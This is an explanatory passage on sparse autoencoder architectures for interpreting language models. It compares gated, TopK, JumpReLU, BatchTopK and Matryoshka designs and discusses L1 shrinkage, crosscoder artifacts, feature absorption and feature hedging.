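Gated SAEs removed shrinkage and reconstructed activations better, but the better reconstruction might have had another cause. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on GELU-1L. They trained an ordinary SAE with the L1 penalty, froze its encoder and decoder, and then learned a scale factor and a shift for each feature's strength. The resulting SAE had the same architecture as a gated SAE and differed only in its training. This method also corrected strengths more flexibly than Wright and Sharkey's "Scale" variant, which could rescale a feature's activations but not add a constant to them.

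The correction removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction only a little, leaving most of the gap to the gated SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the gated SAE had mainly learned better encoder and decoder directions. On this view, the L1 penalty does harm throughout training, and adjusting feature strengths afterwards cannot undo it. Wright and Sharkey's "Decoder" variant could repair some of this harm by rotating the decoder columns, but retraining the encoder without a penalty would have destroyed sparsity.

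The DeepMind team judged the decoders separately by discarding the encoders and using an algorithm called gradient pursuit to choose features for each activation vector. Gradient pursuit repeatedly picks the feature that best matches the part of the vector not yet explained, then readjusts the strengths of all the features chosen so far. It is a form of inference-time optimisation, which solves for the feature activations afresh on each input. This is much slower than using an encoder but usually finds a better combination of features.

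When gradient pursuit replaced the encoders, the gated SAEs' decoders did only slightly better at most levels of sparsity, and the best ordinary decoder was about as good as the best gated one. The performance gap between the SAE's own encoder and gradient pursuit was much smaller for the gated SAE, which suggests that much of its advantage lay in the encoder.

The DeepMind team also found that gradient pursuit consistently beat two simpler corrections to ordinary SAEs. The first rescaled the activations after training. The second kept the strongest features the encoder had picked and solved for their strengths on each input, much as statisticians refit after Lasso. Even the second correction fell short, which implies that the encoder was choosing the wrong features as well as underestimating the right ones. But the team did not recommend replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, because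 nobody had carefully studied whether the features it chose were as interpretable.

The strength of the penalty also affected the quality of the decoder. The best ordinary decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, while the best gated decoder came from one with an L0 of about 20. Even when gradient pursuit could use only 10 features per input, it did better with a decoder trained at an L0 of around 100 than with one trained at around 10. An ordinary SAE could therefore learn good directions under a weak penalty, but only by activating many more features.

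Some of those extra features may matter little. Ordinary SAEs tend to have many faint activations that raise L0 but contribute little to the output, and a gate can cut them off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning faint activations from an ordinary SAE might close part of the gap. If so, the damage to the learned directions would be smaller than their comparison suggests.

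## TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: training without an L1 penalty

The gated SAE still needed an L1 penalty to train its gates. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a design with no L1 penalty. OpenAI's TopK SAE fixes the number of active features in advance, while DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold and directly penalises L0, the number of active features.

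### Keeping the k largest features

In June 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* replaced the encoder's ReLU with a function called TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e (x − b_d))

TopK goes back to a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The decoder stays the same, and the main training loss is just the reconstruction error, ‖x − y‖². Researchers set L0 directly by choosing k, so they don't have to search for a suitable λ. Gradient descent adjusts the k remaining activations, and the loss has no term that penalizes their size.

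The OpenAI team trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 family. At the same L0, TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than L1 SAEs, and the gap widened as the number of features grew. Gated SAEs reconstructed about as well as TopK SAEs.

The largest TopK SAE had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. It recovered 98.2% of the layer's contribution by the measure that Bricken and colleagues used, which compares the SAE with zeroing out the layer. But with the SAE's output inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Much of the damage that SAEs do to predictions therefore remains even when they are trained without an L1 penalty.

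### Refitting the strengths as a test for shrinkage

To check whether TopK had removed shrinkage, the OpenAI team ran a refinement test, similar to refitting after Lasso in statistics. They ran the encoder on an input and recorded which features were active. Then they froze that set and the decoder, and searched for the non-negative activations that minimised the reconstruction error. If an SAE shrinks its activations, the refitted values should be higher on average than the encoder's.

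The refined activations were higher than the originals in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. Refinement improved reconstruction for both, but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from the decoder's directions or from the choice of active features. DeepMind's earlier rescale-and-shift test on ordinary SAEs had also suggested that correcting activation sizes fixes only part of the problem.

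Bal's toy-network experiment repeated this test with about four features active per input. Refinement raised the L1 SAE's strengths by 22.5%, while a TopK SAE's strengths fell by only 0.05% on average. Refinement still cut the TopK SAE's error by 65%, so its encoder often got individual strengths wrong, but the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

One part of OpenAI's result does not seem to hold in the toy network. Before refinement, the L1 SAEs' error was only about a third higher than the TopK SAEs'. Refinement removed 91% of the L1 SAEs' error, which would bring it well below that of the TopK SAEs. But the L1 penalty seems to have harmed the directions too. At this sparsity, TopK SAEs recovered the directions of all 22 features that the network represented well, while L1 SAEs recovered 77% of them on average.

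### A learned threshold and an L0 penalty

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed the JumpReLU SAE. Each feature has its own threshold θ, which training adjusts. If the feature's pre-activation is above θ, it passes through unchanged, and otherwise the activation is zero. A gated SAE with shared weights can compute the same function, but the JumpReLU SAE has a simpler loss:

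L = ‖x − y‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is L0, so an active feature costs λ whatever its strength.

The threshold θ is hard to train. On any single token, a tiny change in θ almost never switches the feature on or off, so the gradient with respect to θ is almost always zero, as it is for a gate.

The *average* loss over all tokens does have a useful slope. Raising θ from 1 to 1.01 switches the feature off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie between those values. On each of them, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error usually rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss is

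(E[I | π = θ] − λ) p(θ)

where π is the feature's pre-activation, p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and I is the increase in reconstruction error from switching the feature off. The expectation E averages I over tokens that are exactly at the threshold. If that average is less than λ, the feature isn't worth its cost there, and gradient descent raises the threshold.

A training batch rarely contains a token exactly at the threshold, so the DeepMind team use all tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around it. Each token contributes (I − λ)/ε to the estimated slope, where ε is the width of the window. Widening the window makes the estimate less noisy because it includes more tokens, but also more biased because some of them are too far from the threshold.

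This method is a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output and loss with the real step function, but gradient descent uses a substitute derivative that is nonzero inside the window.

For a single feature, switching off an activation of strength θ increases the squared error by θ². The threshold therefore settles where θ² = λ, so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1. The table applies this to three perpendicular features with strengths of 5, 2 and 0.4, assuming each SAE has learned the directions perfectly. The L1 row uses Wright and Sharkey's penalty, which subtracts 0.512.

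| Method | Strength 5 | Strength 2 | Strength 0.4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 4.488 | 1.488 | 0 | 0.68 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| JumpReLU, L0 penalty of 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.16 |

All three methods keep the same two features, so the L1 SAE's additional error of 0.52 is entirely due to shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues inferred from the design of JumpReLU SAEs that they have no shrinkage, but did not measure it with γ or a refinement test. The inference is strong because the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder train on reconstruction error alone. If multiplying all of a feature's activations by some constant would reduce the error, training can make that change by rescaling the feature's encoder weights and bias. A fully trained JumpReLU SAE should therefore gain nothing from Wright and Sharkey's scale factors, and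 its γ should be 1. Individual activations can still be too high or too low, as in Bal's TopK SAEs.

### JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B

The DeepMind team compared the three designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens each, at three layers and three sites per layer. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently preserved more of the model's performance than gated SAEs, and they matched TopK SAEs or, often, did slightly better. They also took less compute to train, since they need neither a sorting step nor a second pass through the decoder.

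Five raters judged how interpretable 405 features were without knowing which design each came from, and their ratings were similar across the three designs. All these results come from one model, though the team mentions similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

### The costs of dropping L1

A TopK SAE activates k features on every token, however many are present. If k = 2 and a token has features of strengths 5, 4 and 3, the SAE drops the third, giving a squared error of 9. If a token has one real feature and some faint interference, the SAE activates the interference too. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 would keep all three features on the first token and exclude the interference on the second. The OpenAI team called a fixed k "likely suboptimal" and suggested constraining the average L0 instead.

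*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that keeps the nk largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more than k features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. The paper criticises JumpReLU's penalty because it doesn't let users set L0 in advance, so reaching a particular L0 takes a lot of tuning. *Jumping Ahead* had already included a variant that penalises the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target, and in a test on Gemma 2 9B, L0 came close to the targets.

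Dead features are a second problem, at least for TopK. A feature that never makes the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't recover. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's SAEs died. OpenAI reduced this to 7% in its largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. The JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B had few dead features without such a term.

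TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and these features tend to be harder to interpret. In DeepMind's tests they made up less than 0.06% of all features, or fewer than 80 per SAE. But 80 such features would account for at least eight of the active features on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated SAEs may be close to the best reconstruction possible without very frequent features, in which case part of JumpReLU's advantage depends on those features.

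### Which designs researchers use now

JumpReLU has become a common choice, usually with changes to its penalty. In January 2025, Anthropic published preliminary notes on a training recipe that combines JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, a type of penalty it had set aside a year earlier. Unlike DeepMind's L0 penalty, the tanh penalty also affects the encoder and decoder, so it could in principle shrink activations, but in practice it should shrink them very little. At the recommended settings, the penalty is 20 tanh(4a) for a contribution of size a, which is close to 20 for any a above 1. In the one-feature case, a feature is worth keeping only if its squared strength exceeds 20, or its strength exceeds about 4.5. The tanh curve is almost flat there, so the penalty works much like a count of active features.

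DeepMind uses JumpReLU in its latest public collection of SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The training loss penalises the squared distance between L0 and a target value, and adds a second penalty on features that are active too often. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers elsewhere also use these SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, tests them along with Llama Scope, another set of JumpReLU SAEs.

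*Gemma Scope 2* also uses Matryoshka training, which requires each of several nested groups of features to reconstruct the input on its own. The smallest group contains the first few features, and each larger group includes the one before it, up to the full set. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the earliest features.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK scored best on five of the eight, including measures of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, even though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some others. Better reconstruction did not reliably make SAEs more useful, which matters for shrinkage because most of the evidence for the new designs concerns reconstruction at a given L0.

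Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, try to repair the L1 penalty by giving each feature its own weight, which falls as the feature's average activation rises. They argue that this removes shrinkage and avoids the dead features of TopK. In a synthetic test with strongly overlapping features, over 95% of a TopK SAE's features died, compared with about 41% for their method, but they trained TopK without the extra loss term normally used to keep its features alive. The average activation that sets each weight also includes tokens where the feature is absent, so a rare feature can get a heavy penalty even if it is strong when present, and its activations may still shrink.

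### Where L1 shrinkage still misleads

Shrinkage distorts comparisons between feature strengths. In the example above, the strongest feature is 2.5 times as strong as the second, but its activation in the L1 SAE is 3 times as large. The distortion can be much worse when researchers compare two models.

A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models, such as a base model and the chat model made from it. Each feature has one activation but two decoder columns, one per model. If the base model's column is zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and researchers had taken such features to be concepts that chat training introduced.

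Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can create this appearance. The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the two column lengths, so it shrinks the feature's contribution to each model separately. If a feature has a strength of 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty again subtracts 0.512, the contributions become 4.488 and zero, and a shared feature looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this "Complete Shrinkage".

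They also found a second artifact of the L1 penalty, which they call "Latent Decoupling". A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared feature or with a separate feature for each model. The L1 penalty can be the same either way, because it adds up the lengths of the decoder columns. BatchTopK discourages the duplication because it limits the number of active features, and two separate features both count toward that limit.

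To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues adapted Wright and Sharkey's scale factors. For each apparently chat-only feature, they took its direction in the chat model and calculated the scale factor that best fit the base model's activations. They then divided this by the factor that best fit the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They could tell the two artifacts apart by running the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error, because a completely shrunken feature shows up in the error.

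An L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which failed this test. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same L0, most of the apparently chat-only features passed, and there was almost no sign of complete shrinkage. The two crosscoders captured the difference in the models' behaviour about equally well, so the L1 penalty had mainly caused errors in labelling which model a feature belonged to. The experiments covered only the middle layers of small models, though similar effects appeared in Llama 3 models.

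### Missing and mixed features with other causes

A feature's activation can also be zero when its concept is present, for reasons unrelated to L1 shrinkage. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead, and its decoder column includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this effect "feature absorption".

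Absorption happens when one concept always implies another, because using one combined feature is sparser than using two. If two perpendicular features both have strength 1, combining them reduces an L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.4λ and an L0 penalty from 2λ to λ, so replacing L1 with L0 doesn't remove the incentive to combine them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

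The reconstruction error causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated in *Feature Hedging* using SAEs with too few features. When two concepts are correlated but the SAE has room for only one, the SAE can lower its error by mixing part of the second concept into the first one's direction. They tested this with a one-feature SAE and two concepts, where the second occurred only alongside the first. The learned direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the first one's weight, and a stronger L1 penalty did not help.

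However, if the second concept sometimes occurs alone, a strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging, because mixing that concept into the feature would make the feature activate more often. This may be why BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its innermost groups are in effect very small SAEs.
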